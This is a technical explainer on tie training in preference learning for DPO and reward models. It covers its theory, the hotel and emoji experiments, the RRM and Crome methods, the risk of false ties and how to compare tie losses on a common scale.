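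Real labels can depart from the textbook case. Annotators may like long answers for their length alone. Even if every label is correct, winners may be longer by about the same amount whether they are much better or barely better. A positive weight on length then widens the winner's reward margin on the close pairs.

### Why more strict pairs don't help

The averages in the two equations depend on the source of the data, not the size of the sample. More pairs from the same source estimate them more precisely, so w_s settles closer to 0.133 instead of falling to zero. Moya and colleagues express this as a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one after deployment. One part of the bound comes from estimation error and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The other part comes from the change in the data between training and deployment,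 and more training data does not reduce it.

The weight on length is harmless while length keeps its old relation to quality. In the example, the winner's average lead is 0.333 × 0.2 + 0.133 × 0.15 = 0.087. If better responses are instead shorter by 0.15 on average in deployment, the lead drops to 0.047, a little over half its former size. If length becomes unrelated to quality, it favors neither response on average, but it still adds noise to every comparison.

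*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compared training sets of 200 to 2,000 preference pairs for tasks such as picking and placing objects. The baseline methods improved only marginally with more data, while a method that also used annotators' stated reasons kept improving. The paper attributes the baselines' plateau to spurious features. This explanation fits the theory, though a plateau can have other causes.

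### What ties add

On a tie pair, the balanced-label loss is close to log 2 + Δ²/8 when Δ is small. If the two responses have the same accuracy, Δ is w_s times their difference in length. The average loss over the ties is therefore about log 2 + v_tie w_s²/8, where v_tie is the average squared difference in length. The second term penalizes the length weight but not the accuracy weight, which is what Moya and colleagues mean when they say that ties add curvature only in spurious directions.

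Let ρ be the strict fraction, the share of training pairs that are strict. Mixing in the ties changes the equations to

ρM_qq w_q + ρM_qs w_s = 2ρm_q / β

ρM_qs w_q + (ρM_ss + (1 − ρ)v_tie) w_s = 2ρm_s / β

With 25% ties and v_tie = 1, the equations in the example become 0.75w_q + 0.375w_s = 0.3 and 0.375w_q + w_s = 0.225. The weight on length falls from 0.133 to 0.092, and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.333 to 0.354.

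The first equation is the old one multiplied by 0.75, so w_q + 0.5w_s still equals 0.4. The weight on accuracy therefore rises by half of what the weight on length loses. If length had no weight, accuracy would have a weight of 0.4, the same as in training without the length feature. Moya and colleagues call this decontaminating the quality weights.

Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes every weight, is much less effective here. Dividing the new equations by 0.75 shows that the ties raise the second moment of length from 1 to 1.333. Weight decay would instead add 0.333 to the second moments of both features, giving weights of 0.251 for accuracy and 0.131 for length, with most of the penalty falling on accuracy.

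If better responses are again shorter by 0.15 after deployment, the tie-trained model's average lead is 0.057 instead of 0.047. On data like the training set, the lead falls only slightly, from 0.087 to 0.085.

Corollary 6.3 of the paper limits how much spurious weight can remain. If the spurious features vary equally and independently of one another, with second moment v_strict in the strict pairs and v_tie in the ties, then

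(spurious weight with ties) / (spurious weight without) ≤ ρv_strict / (ρv_strict + (1 − ρ)v_tie)

With several spurious features, "weight" means the norm of their weight vector. In the example, the bound is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, and the actual ratio is 0.092 / 0.133 = 0.69. Ties between responses that differ more in length have more effect. At v_tie = 5, the bound falls to 0.375 and the actual ratio to 0.31.

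With only one feature of each kind, solving the equations gives the exact ratio, which has the same form as the bound but replaces v_strict with M_ss − M_qs²/M_qq, the part of the variation in length that accuracy doesn't account for. In the example this part is 0.75, so the ratio is 0.5625 / 0.8125 = 0.69. A stronger correlation between length and accuracy makes this part smaller, so a given share of ties reduces the weight on length more.

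The companion post also gives a geometric explanation. A strict pair only requires one score to be higher than the other, which rules out half of the possible weight vectors. A tie requires the scores to be equal, which confines the weights to a flat surface with one fewer dimension.

### Tests with linear models and neural networks

Moya and colleagues first tested the formulas on simulated data with five quality features and five spurious ones. When score differences were small, the trained weights on the spurious features matched the predictions. At larger differences, the formula predicted weights that were too low because the logistic loss curves less there than the parabola. Correcting for the average curvature restored the match.

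The reduction from ties also matched Corollary 6.3. In this test, the spurious features varied five times as much in the ties as in the strict pairs. According to the companion post, tie training cut the spurious weights to a third of their former size, which is what the formula predicts at about 29% ties. In another simulation, ties moved the quality weights about 80% of the way to their values from training without spurious features. This still worked when the tied items differed slightly in quality.

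These simulations represent more than one problem. In one setup, the simulated annotators' choices depend on the spurious features themselves, contrary to the assumption that only quality matters. In another, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone. In this second setup, the spurious weights rose early in training and drifted back down, but were still above the predicted level after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score differences too large for the approximation. The cancellation in the last row of the table would also produce this rise and fall, since length gets weight at the first update and loses it as the fit improves.

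The result of a test of deployment error is harder to explain. The spurious features reversed after training, and accuracy stayed just below chance even with 50,000 training pairs. But under the listed settings, the labels again follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone, so more data should have removed the weight on spurious features. The experiment capped the size of the weights, which can shift some weight onto correlated features, though probably not enough to push accuracy below chance. The experiment's code may differ from its description.

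The neural-network test drops the assumption that features are visible and fixed. A random network first scrambled the quality and spurious features together, and a small second network learned to score the scrambled inputs. Moya and colleagues then tested the second network on pairs with the spurious correlations reversed. When trained on strict pairs alone, it ranked about 25% of the reversed pairs correctly, with no improvement as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy on the reversed pairs reached about 70% by 32,000 training pairs, with little or no loss of accuracy on data like the training set.

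During training, one spurious feature predicted true quality better than the quality features did, because the quality features had several times more noise. A model had to rely on that spurious feature to fit the data well. The listed tie construction favored training with ties, since it paired each item with a copy whose spurious features had the opposite sign, and the test later made the same change. The experiment shows that ties can work under favorable conditions when the model has to find the features itself.

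### The hotel experiment

For the language-model test, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better for the user. Seven other attributes, including street number, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated with it at 0.99 in the training data. All 5,000 strict pairs had correct labels.

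They then added enough ties to make up 30% of the training set. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, with a randomly chosen winner. In the informative ties, one hotel got the most impressive value of every spurious attribute and the other got the least impressive. In the less informative ties, the spurious attributes followed the small remaining difference in quality, so the contrast was weaker.

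| Training | Same correlations as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With less informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties recovered most of the accuracy lost under reversed correlations and cost nothing on familiar data. Some sensitivity to the spurious attributes clearly remained, because a model that ignored them would do equally well on all three tests. It is also odd that the model did better with reversed correlations than with none, which a single leftover weight in the old direction can't explain. (The 74.0% may be a misprint. The paper splits it into 74.5% when the first hotel is better and 77.8% when the second is, and an average can't be lower than both.)

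The tie-trained models saw more data, since the ties were added to the full set of strict pairs. The companion post gives two reasons why this doesn't explain the gain. Extra strict pairs didn't help the small neural network, and the two kinds of ties gave different results with the same amount of data. The second reason is stronger because it comes from the same experiment. It rules out the amount of data as the cause of the gap between 77% and 87%, but not of the rise from 64% to 77%. Training a model on the same number of additional strict pairs would have shown whether extra data caused that rise.

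### Assumptions, and the step from DPO to a reward model

DPO measures weights relative to the policy that training starts from. Moya and colleagues point out that setting those starting weights to zero and β to 1 turns the DPO loss into the ordinary reward-model loss, so every equation above also holds for reward models. The result is somewhat stronger for a linear reward model because ties pull its spurious weights to zero, whereas in DPO they pull the policy's spurious preferences back to those of the original model, whatever those were.

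The neural-network test used a reward model, with β = 1. The paper also includes a small simulation of reward learning with five items, three quality features and one spurious feature. Training on strict pairs alone left weight on the spurious feature, no matter how many pairs were used, and adding ties reduced that weight towards zero. But in the strict pairs, the spurious feature differed only when one of the quality features differed by the same amount. No amount of such data could separate the two features, so the simulation violates the theory's condition that spurious and quality features are not perfectly correlated.

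A real reward model ends in a linear layer, so its score is a weighted sum of the features the network computes. But training usually changes those features too. The companion post argues that reweighting existing features may be the easiest way to lower the loss during a short fine-tuning run, which is plausible but unproven.

The less realistic assumption is that score differences are small. Replacing the logistic function with a straight line introduces an error in the win probability of less than 0.02 when Δ is at most 1, but 0.12 at Δ = 2. Trained reward models often separate responses by more than that. The formulas then no longer give reliable numbers, although the exact balanced-label loss still has its minimum at Δ = 0.

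With several spurious features, the general theorem requires a further condition, which excludes ties that reduce one spurious influence while strengthening another. Such ties could occur in practice. For example, if longer answers also tend to have more bullet points, and the responses in every tie differ only in length, some of the weight may move from length to bullet points. Using tied responses that differ in many ways at once reduces this risk.

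### Does this only change the dataset?

Tie training counters spurious correlations by changing the data and leaves the loss unchanged. It is similar to rebalancing a dataset, but rebalancing usually requires someone to know which feature to balance. With ties, the random or two-way labels break the link between winning and every feature that differs within the pairs, so nobody has to list those features in advance.

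### Does it need access to true quality?

Someone still has to judge that the two responses are equally good. If those judgments are systematically wrong, tie training reproduces the error. Tie training can help when a model relies on spurious features despite correct labels, but it can't fix labels that reward the wrong qualities.

Suppose annotators label most pairs after a quick reading, and an expert checks a smaller number thoroughly. Training on pairs that look unequal at first glance but that the expert judges equal teaches the reward model to give less weight to features that impress a hurried reader. It doesn't reduce the weight of features that also fool the expert.

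Some ties can be created without judging quality. In RRM, Liu and colleagues created ties from responses to unrelated prompts. They argue that ordinary reward training can't separate signals that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't. Two off-topic responses differ mainly in such artifacts, so labeling them as tied discourages the reward model from using these differences. Moya and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

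### Slight preferences

An annotator who finds two nearly equal responses could also compare them more closely, decide which is slightly better, and add an ordinary strict pair. This would seem to teach the model something about quality while still weakening its reliance on length.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* replies that tie training weakens reliance on spurious features by making the longer response win half the time. Balanced labels do this automatically, but the winners of slight preferences still tend to be a little longer, because length correlates with quality. As the two responses approach equality, this problem fades, but so does the extra information about quality. Judging near-equal responses also takes more work, and length is most likely to sway those judgments.

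In the worked example, a small bias toward longer responses is enough to cancel the benefit of ties. If slight preferences replace the 25% of pairs that are ties, and the responses in each pair differ negligibly in quality and by 1 in length, the weight on length depends on how often the longer response wins. At 50%, the weight is 0.092, the same as with ties. At 53%, the benefit has almost disappeared. At 55%, the weight is 0.154, higher than the 0.133 from the original strict pairs alone.

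A slight preference is still informative when a reliable annotator has found a real difference, and a balanced label discards that information. The argument for balanced labels is strongest when the difference is small compared with the annotator's own bias.

### Aimed preferences

A developer could also build strict pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature, such as a correct short answer paired with a slightly worse long one. The companion post calls these aimed preferences. They act on a spurious feature more directly than ties do, but only if the developer can name and measure that feature.

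Aimed pairs can also overcorrect, because they keep lowering the weight on length after it reaches zero. In the worked example, if the difference in quality is again negligible, the weight reaches zero when just under 5% of the data are aimed pairs. At 25%, it falls to −0.52, and the reward model penalizes length four times as strongly as it used to reward it. Ties stop changing the weight when the two scores are equal, so a developer who adds too many is much less likely to create the opposite bias.

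According to the companion post, an aimed pair reduces the spurious weight more than a tie does, but a tie reduces it nearly as much when that weight is large. The second claim depends on how the developer labels the ties. If length gives the worse response a lead of 4 points, the slope of the loss is 0.98 on an aimed pair and 0.96 on a tie included in both orders, but only 0.48 on a tie with a soft label. A few aimed pairs therefore correct a known bias more efficiently than ties do, provided that the developer checks when to stop.

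## Which pairs to train on as ties, and what wrong labels do

The theory behind tie training assumes that tied responses are equally good and differ only in spurious features. Real pairs can fail either condition. If the reward model already gives both responses the same score, the tie loss has zero gradient and the model learns nothing from the pair. If one response is better, the loss shrinks a score difference that the model should keep. The benefit of a tie loss therefore depends on where the developer gets the ties.

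### Answers to unrelated questions

The easiest ties to make need no judgment of quality. RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes them from answers written for other prompts. Suppose a dataset contains a question about boiling eggs, one about income tax and one about Roman history, each with a better and a worse answer. For the egg question, RRM labels either egg answer better than any of the four unrelated answers, which gives eight strict pairs. The four unrelated answers also form six pairs among themselves, which RRM labels as ties because none of those answers addresses the egg question.

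Liu and colleagues matched each prompt in their collection of about 700,000 pairs with two others at random. This gives 14 new pairs for every original one, or nearly ten million. After filtering out pairs that an earlier model already predicted well, they trained on 2.4 million pairs, including the original ones. In the original data, the longer response won about 60% of the time. The new pairs weaken the link between length and winning, because every response now wins under its own prompt and loses under others, whatever its length.

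RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The table breaks this result down and adds two later experiments by Srivastava and colleagues. All three experiments used 9B Gemma 2 models. Each cell gives accuracy without RRM's extra pairs, then with them.

| Experiment | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, pairwise preference model | 51.5% → 65.6% | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% |
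| Srivastava, pairwise preference model | 63.6% → 71.1% | 77.5% → 74.7% | 85.9% → 87.3% |
| Srivastava, Bradley–Terry | 58.9% → 69.2% | 69.3% → 73.1% | 91.2% → 94.4% |

Scores on Chat Hard, where the worse answer often looks deceptively good, improved in every experiment. Safety and Reasoning scores each rose in some experiments and fell in others, so the drop in Reasoning that Liu and colleagues found is not a consistent effect of the method.

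They suggest that quality in reasoning and safety may depend less on the prompt than RRM assumes. For example, an arithmetic mistake is a mistake regardless of the question. They acknowledge a similar problem with harmful content. If two answers are unrelated to the prompt, but one is harmless and the other explains how to hurt someone, RRM labels the pair a tie, although most developers would want the harmful answer to score lower whatever the prompt. They propose screening such pairs with a safety model or another language model that follows written rules, but they didn't test either.

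RRM also adds strict pairs, so it isn't clear how much of its gain comes from the ties. Liu and colleagues removed the ties in one experiment, but they measured only the resulting policies, which changed little. The theory doesn't cover these ties either. Moya and colleagues point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that answers to different questions generally differ in their quality features too, so training on such a pair also changes the weights on quality.

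### Crome's comparison of ties

Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tie while developing Crome. They started with about 60,000 strict pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed five qualities that matter in an answer, then rewrote answers to make one quality better or worse. When a prompt asked for a table of causes of global warming, the list included format and conciseness, which would be spurious features for many other prompts.

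The rewrites gave about ten new strict pairs for every original pair, and the ties added about one more. After the same kind of filtering as in RRM, the training set was about 3.5 times its original size.

They trained one version of Crome without ties and others with ties from different sources:

- Paraphrases: an answer and a reworded copy of it.
- Content-matched rewrites: the better answer and a version of the worse one, rewritten to match the better one's content but keep its own style.
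- Unrelated questions: two answers to one question, placed under another. Some of these pairs are an answer and its deliberately improved or worsened copy.

Training with any kind of tie did better than training without ties. Ties using unrelated questions had the best average on RewardBench, 5.4 points above RRM, and the best result on Chat Hard. Content-matched rewrites did best on reWordBench, gaining 12.5 points, presumably also over RRM. An equal mix of the two came first on neither benchmark. Srivastava and colleagues show the other averages only as bars in a chart and don't state how many points each kind of tie added over training without ties.

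They doubt paraphrases for two reasons. First, changing an answer's style can accidentally change its content, as in the stilted version of the painkiller instructions. Second, the changes a paraphrasing model typically makes may not resemble the differences between the responses a reward model scores in use. If paraphrases rarely add bullet points or a flattering opening, they can't teach the reward model to ignore either.

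Content-matched rewrites have a related weakness. If the worse answer is short because it omits a step, adding the step also makes it longer. The two answers end up about the same length, so the reward model learns nothing about length from the tie. Pairing the original answers with an unrelated question makes them equal without rewriting, so they still differ in length.

Using unrelated questions to create ties has a drawback that Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss. A flexible reward model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off-topic, and still reward length when the answers are relevant. The improvement on ordinary benchmarks suggests that at least some of what the model learns from off-topic answers also applies to relevant ones.

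The table gives the results for Crome with unrelated-question ties, using a Bradley–Terry model built on Gemma 2 9B. The second column is accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, Crome was slightly less accurate than ordinary training, but it was much more accurate on other data. A developer who tested only on those held-out pairs would have concluded that Crome didn't work. The table's results come from training on Crome's strict pairs and ties together, so they don't show the effect of the ties alone.

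### Same content, different length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generated responses that would have made natural ties, but used them to create strict pairs. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, then used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants, half with the same content at a different length and half with different content at the same length.

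Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. Kim and colleagues shorten A to B's length while keeping its content. If B now scores higher than the shortened A, they attribute A's original lead to its length. They flag a pair as biased if more than half of such rewrites reverse the ranking, and 47% of pairs meet this threshold. For each reversal, they add a strict pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also add pairs in which an answer beats a copy of the same length with worse content.

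This argument relies on A and its shortened version being equally good, but Kim and colleagues exclude ties from training, so the reward model never directly learns that the two are equal. The new labels are also questionable because they depend on a length-biased reward model judging content correctly once the lengths match, and on the shortening having removed nothing useful. A classifier checked the variants but rejected fewer than 1% of them.

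The training removed the reward model's length bias but did not teach it to recognize quality on the benchmarks tested. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about the 50% expected by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before training and 50.6% after, and accuracy on its Chat category fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

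The policies did improve. A 3B policy trained by reinforcement learning with the original reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.0% against Llama 2 7B Chat. With the new reward model, the win rate rose to 37.2% and the answers were about half as long. A policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality, wrote equally short answers but won only 12.2%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. The new reward model apparently contained useful information that RewardBench scores didn't reflect.

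### Choosing ties by their score difference

RRM and Crome generate far more pairs than they need and then filter them. *Selective Tie Learning* asks which ties from a large pool are worth training on. Moya and colleagues start with a model trained only on strict pairs and measure its reliance on spurious features as the average squared contribution of those features to Δ on such pairs. A tie's influence is the rate at which this reliance falls as the tie enters training with a small weight. For a linear model,

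influence = (β / 2N) × tanh(Δ/2) × a

where N is the number of strict pairs and Δ is the current score difference on the tie. The tanh factor is the strength of the pull. The factor a, the alignment, depends on the direction of the pull and on how the other weights readjust.

If length is the only spurious feature, the two factors always increase together. A tie whose responses differ twice as much in length has twice the score difference and, when differences are small, about four times the influence.

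With several spurious features, training on a correctly labeled tie can still increase the model's overall reliance on them. Suppose length has a weight of 0.3 and the number of bullet points a weight of 0.1. In one tie, the longer response has one more unit of length but two fewer bullet points, so Δ is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Training could reduce Δ to 0.05 by lowering the length weight to 0.29 and raising the bullet-point weight to 0.12. If the average squared difference in bullet points across the strict pairs is twice that in length, overall reliance rises slightly, from 0.110 to 0.113.

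Computing influence exactly requires the spurious features and the curvature of the training loss, which developers of language models rarely have. The absolute score difference, Δ, requires only scoring both responses. Moya and colleagues prove that Δ is the best substitute on average if the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the strict pairs. Expected influence is then proportional to Δ tanh(Δ/2), which is 0.46 at Δ = 1 and 1.52 at Δ = 2. A large Δ also suggests that the responses differ in the features the model relies on most.

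In the linear simulations, the formula's predictions of the effect of adding a single tie were off by about 4%. The 100 ties with the largest score differences were as useful as about 300 randomly chosen ones.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks, each with 5,000 strict pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The first was a new version of the hotel task, in which each tie paired a hotel with a copy that had another hotel's irrelevant details. In the second, the safe response was the better one and usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis.

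| Ties added | Hotels, reversed correlation | Hotels, no correlation | Emojis, reversed correlation | Emojis, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest score differences | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the model ranked 30.5% of the hotel pairs correctly when the correlation was reversed. A well-chosen quarter of the pool therefore recovered nearly all of the possible gain on hotels, but less of it on emojis. Choosing ties with a more compute-intensive estimate of influence worked about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. Training on the whole pool of emoji ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%, but the hotel ties caused no such drop.

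The timing of the ties also mattered. The results above come from training on strict pairs and ties together from the start. Moya and colleagues also tried adding ties in a second round, to the model already trained on strict pairs. With all 2,000 hotel ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation reached only 80.2%. The typical score difference between equally good hotels rose from 5.2 to 5.7 in the second round, compared with 0.7 when training included ties from the start. Moya and colleagues suspect that the model trained on strict pairs is a poor starting point once many ties have changed the objective.

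### A large difference may also mean a false tie

If a good reward model gives two supposedly equal responses very different scores, one of them may really be better. Choosing the ties with the largest score differences can therefore select mislabeled pairs. Moya and colleagues don't discuss this possibility; they assume the ties are valid and leave the construction of reliable ones to future work. In their language-model experiments, they built every tie by changing only details that don't affect quality, so those experiments couldn't have revealed the problem.

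Keeping only ties with large score differences could greatly increase the share of false ties, even if the pool contains few. Suppose 100 of 2,000 ties are false, and score differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for true ties and on 2 in the better response's favor for false ones. Keeping only pairs more than 2 points apart leaves about 86 true ties and 50 false ones, so the share of false ties rises from 5% to 37%.

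The filters in RRM and Crome carry the same risk, since both discard ties that an earlier model scores almost equally. But ranking pairs by score difference reduces the work of checking. In this example, an annotator would need to read only 136 pairs instead of 2,000 to find half of the false ties, and training would be most affected by those ties.

### How far false ties shrink a real difference

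Suppose one response is better by a true score difference of 2, so it wins 88% of comparisons. Annotators judge many pairs like this one, but 30% of the labels are balanced ties. The average target is then

0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.767

and the loss is lowest at Δ = log(0.767 / 0.233), or about 1.19. The difference shrinks by about 40% but keeps its sign. The table compares false ties with reversed labels, which name the wrong winner.

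| Share of wrong labels | Fitted Δ with false ties | Fitted Δ with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | −1.42 |

A false tie moves the average target half as far as a reversed label does. False ties alone can't reverse the order of the two responses, because the average target stays above one half as long as some labels are correct.

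False ties still shrink the fitted reward differences, especially large ones. With 30% false ties, the average target can't exceed 0.85, so the fitted difference can't exceed 1.73 however bad the worse response is. True differences of 2 and 4 become 1.19 and 1.64, which makes a serious error look only a little worse than a moderate one. A smaller difference is also easier for a spurious feature to overcome. If padding gives the worse response an extra 1.5 points, that response still loses at the true difference of 2, but wins once the difference has shrunk to 1.19.

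### How the error spreads to other pairs

This calculation treats the pair as if the reward model could fit it separately from other pairs. But the same parameters score every response, so training on a false tie also changes the scores of other responses.

The linear example from the theory of tie training shows how. Before any ties were added, accuracy had a weight of 0.333 and length a weight of 0.133. Now suppose that ties make up 25% of the data and that some of them are false. The responses in a false tie differ by 1 in accuracy as well as in length, and the two differences are unrelated.

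| Ties that are false | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| One in five | 0.327 | 0.102 |
| All | 0.251 | 0.131 |

When one tie in five is false, most of the reduction in the length weight remains, but accuracy counts for slightly less than it did without ties. This affects every pair whose responses differ in accuracy, even correctly labeled ones. If all the ties are false, the weights are the same as with ordinary weight decay, because the ties penalize accuracy as much as length.

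A changed digit in a proof is a particularly hard case. Suppose a language model paraphrases a ten-line proof and breaks it by changing a 17 to an 11. A check of overall similarity would probably still accept the pair because almost every word matches. If the developer labels the pair a tie, nearly everything the two versions share cancels out of Δ, leaving the error as the main difference.

The false tie does the most harm to a reward model that detects the error. If the model misses the error, it gives both versions the same score and the label has no effect. But if it scores the correct proof, say, 3 points higher, the slope of the tie loss is 0.45, close to its maximum of 0.5, and training weakens the features that detected the error. The model probably uses the same features on other proofs, so it would penalize wrong digits less there too. Selecting pairs by score difference would also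 put this pair near the top of the list.

Strict pairs with equally small changes can counteract this. Crome includes such pairs, because some of its worsened answers differ from the original only in accuracy. But Crome also places an answer and its worsened copy under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The two labels are compatible if accuracy affects the reward model's score only when an answer is relevant. If errors affect the score in the same way under every question, the two labels push the model's weights in opposite directions.

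For paraphrases, a simple program can catch many of these mistakes before training. It can reject any rewrite that changes a number, formula or quotation, and run both versions of a piece of code on the same tests. These checks are much less useful for an argument in plain prose, where dropping the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

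## How strong the constraint should be

Once a developer has reliable ties, they still have to choose how strongly training should pull the scores of tied responses together. Too weak a pull leaves the reward model's spurious preferences in place, while too strong a pull removes real distinctions along with them. Papers report this strength through different settings (λ, θ, ν or the share of ties), so the values mean little until they are on a common scale.

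### The losses on one scale

How strongly a tie loss acts depends on its curvature at Δ = 0 and its slope at large Δ. The curvature, or second derivative, is the rate at which the pull grows as two equal scores begin to separate. The slope at large Δ is the strongest pull the loss can exert. The curvature at Δ = 0 is 1 / (4 + 2ν) for Davidson's model, 2θ / (1 + θ)² for Rao–Kupper and 2λ for the squared penalty.

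The last two columns of the table convert these numbers into score gaps. Each value is the gap between two tied responses at which the tie loss balances the rest of the training loss, assuming the rest pulls their scores apart with constant force.

| Loss on a tie pair | Curvature at Δ = 0 | Slope at large Δ | Gap left by a pull of 0.1 | Gap left by a pull of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.41 | grows without limit |
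| Davidson, ν = 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.81 | grows without limit |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.74 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 1/8 | 1/4 | no limit | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 10 | 20 | no limit | 0.005 | 0.03 |

A squared penalty with λ = 1/8 matches balanced labels when the reward gap is near zero. At larger gaps, only the squared penalty can counter a strong push to separate the two rewards, because its gradient keeps growing with the gap while the gradient from balanced labels levels off. Rao–Kupper looks stronger than balanced labels mainly because it counts a tie as a full win for each response instead of half a win. At half the weight, its curvature at zero would be 3/16, compared with 1/4 for balanced labels, and its maximum slope would be 1/2, the same as theirs.

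Raising the tie parameters weakens the constraint, contrary to what their names suggest. Raising θ from 3 to 10 lowers the curvature from 0.375 to 0.165, and raising ν from 2 to 6 halves it. At higher values, the model assigns more probability to ties even between responses of somewhat different quality, so a tie label is weaker evidence that the scores should be equal. A developer who wants a tighter constraint should therefore put more weight on the ties rather than change θ or ν.

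### Why the score scale matters

By curvature alone, Davidson's loss with ν = 2 seems half as strong as balanced labels. But the two are the same method on different scales. For a strict pair and a tie pair respectively, Davidson's losses can be rewritten as

log(1 + exp(−Δ) + 2 exp(−Δ/2)) = 2 log(1 + exp(−Δ/2))

log(2 cosh(Δ/2) + 2) = 2 log(2 cosh(Δ/4))

The right-hand sides are twice the Bradley–Terry loss and twice the balanced-label loss, each at half the score difference. The best-fitting Davidson scores are therefore exactly twice as far apart as the scores fitted with those two losses together, and they rank every response in the same order.

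In DPO, halving the score difference is the same as halving β. Chen and colleagues used ν = 2 throughout, so their Davidson runs were in effect DPO runs with soft labels at half the stated β. The loss was also doubled, but this should matter little because their optimizer, RMSProp, rescales gradients. This equivalence partly makes up for their lack of a soft-label baseline, because it shows that any gains from Davidson's model over DPO with forced winners did not require a separate tie outcome.

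Values of λ also can't be compared directly between these models. Wu and colleagues applied λ = 10 to a squared difference in a regression model, which gives a curvature of 20. Crome applied λ = 1 to the balanced-label loss in a Bradley–Terry model, which gives a curvature of 1/4. The eightyfold ratio between the curvatures can't be interpreted as a difference in strength, because the two models score responses on different scales. Human ratings fix the scale of a regression model. In a Bradley–Terry model, a point is a change in the log-odds of winning, and training determines how far the scores spread.

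A squared penalty's effect depends on the scale of the model's rewards, so λG² is a better number to compare across models than λ alone, where G is the typical gap between good and bad responses. Suppose λ = 1 and two paraphrases differ by a tenth of G. If G is 1 point, the penalty adds 0.01 to the loss. If G is 8 points, about the average on strict pairs after Chen and colleagues' ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, it adds 0.64.

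Even λG² doesn't make regression and Bradley–Terry models fully comparable, because their main losses behave differently. In regression, both terms are squared, so with λ = 10 a one-point disagreement always adds ten times as much to the loss as a one-point error. The Bradley–Terry loss flattens as the winner's margin Δ grows, and its curvature falls from 0.25 at Δ = 0 to 0.018 at Δ = 4. A squared penalty with a fixed λ therefore becomes stronger relative to the main loss during training.

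### Shrinking every score

A reward model can lower a consistency penalty simply by shrinking all its scores, and how far this pays depends on the loss. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of strict pairs and ties, the gap on each tie is a quarter of the gap on each strict pair, and training can change only the overall scale. The total loss is then lowest at these gaps:

| Constraint | Gap on strict pairs | Gap on ties | Ratio |
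|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 6.09 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Balanced labels | 3.05 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 1/8 | 3.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 1 | 1.48 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 10 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

With λ = 10, the gap on ties is nine times smaller than with balanced labels, yet all five models rank every response identically.

In a regression model, the ratings limit this shrinking but don't prevent it. They limit it because a score that moves toward the average misses its target. Suppose a model's scores equal the true ratings plus noise that depends on the wording, is independent for each paraphrase, and has 5% of the ratings' variance. If training can only scale the scores toward the average rating, the best scaling factor is 0.95 without a penalty and 0.49 with λ = 10.

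Dividing the typical score gap on held-out ties by the average gap on held-out strict pairs gives a relative gap that doesn't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor. Chen and colleagues' measurements on new translation pairs show why this is needed. In the table, the typical gap is the standard deviation of the score difference on ties, and the average gap is the mean difference on strict pairs.

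| Training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, strict pairs only | 1.61 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| DPO, strict pairs and ties | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Rao–Kupper, strict pairs and ties | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Davidson, strict pairs and ties | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO, with one response in each tie labeled the winner, reduced the spread on ties by about two thirds at every β. The gaps on strict pairs shrank even more, so the relative gap got worse. Both tie models cut the relative gap by about half or more, except at β = 1.0, where the reduction was somewhat smaller.

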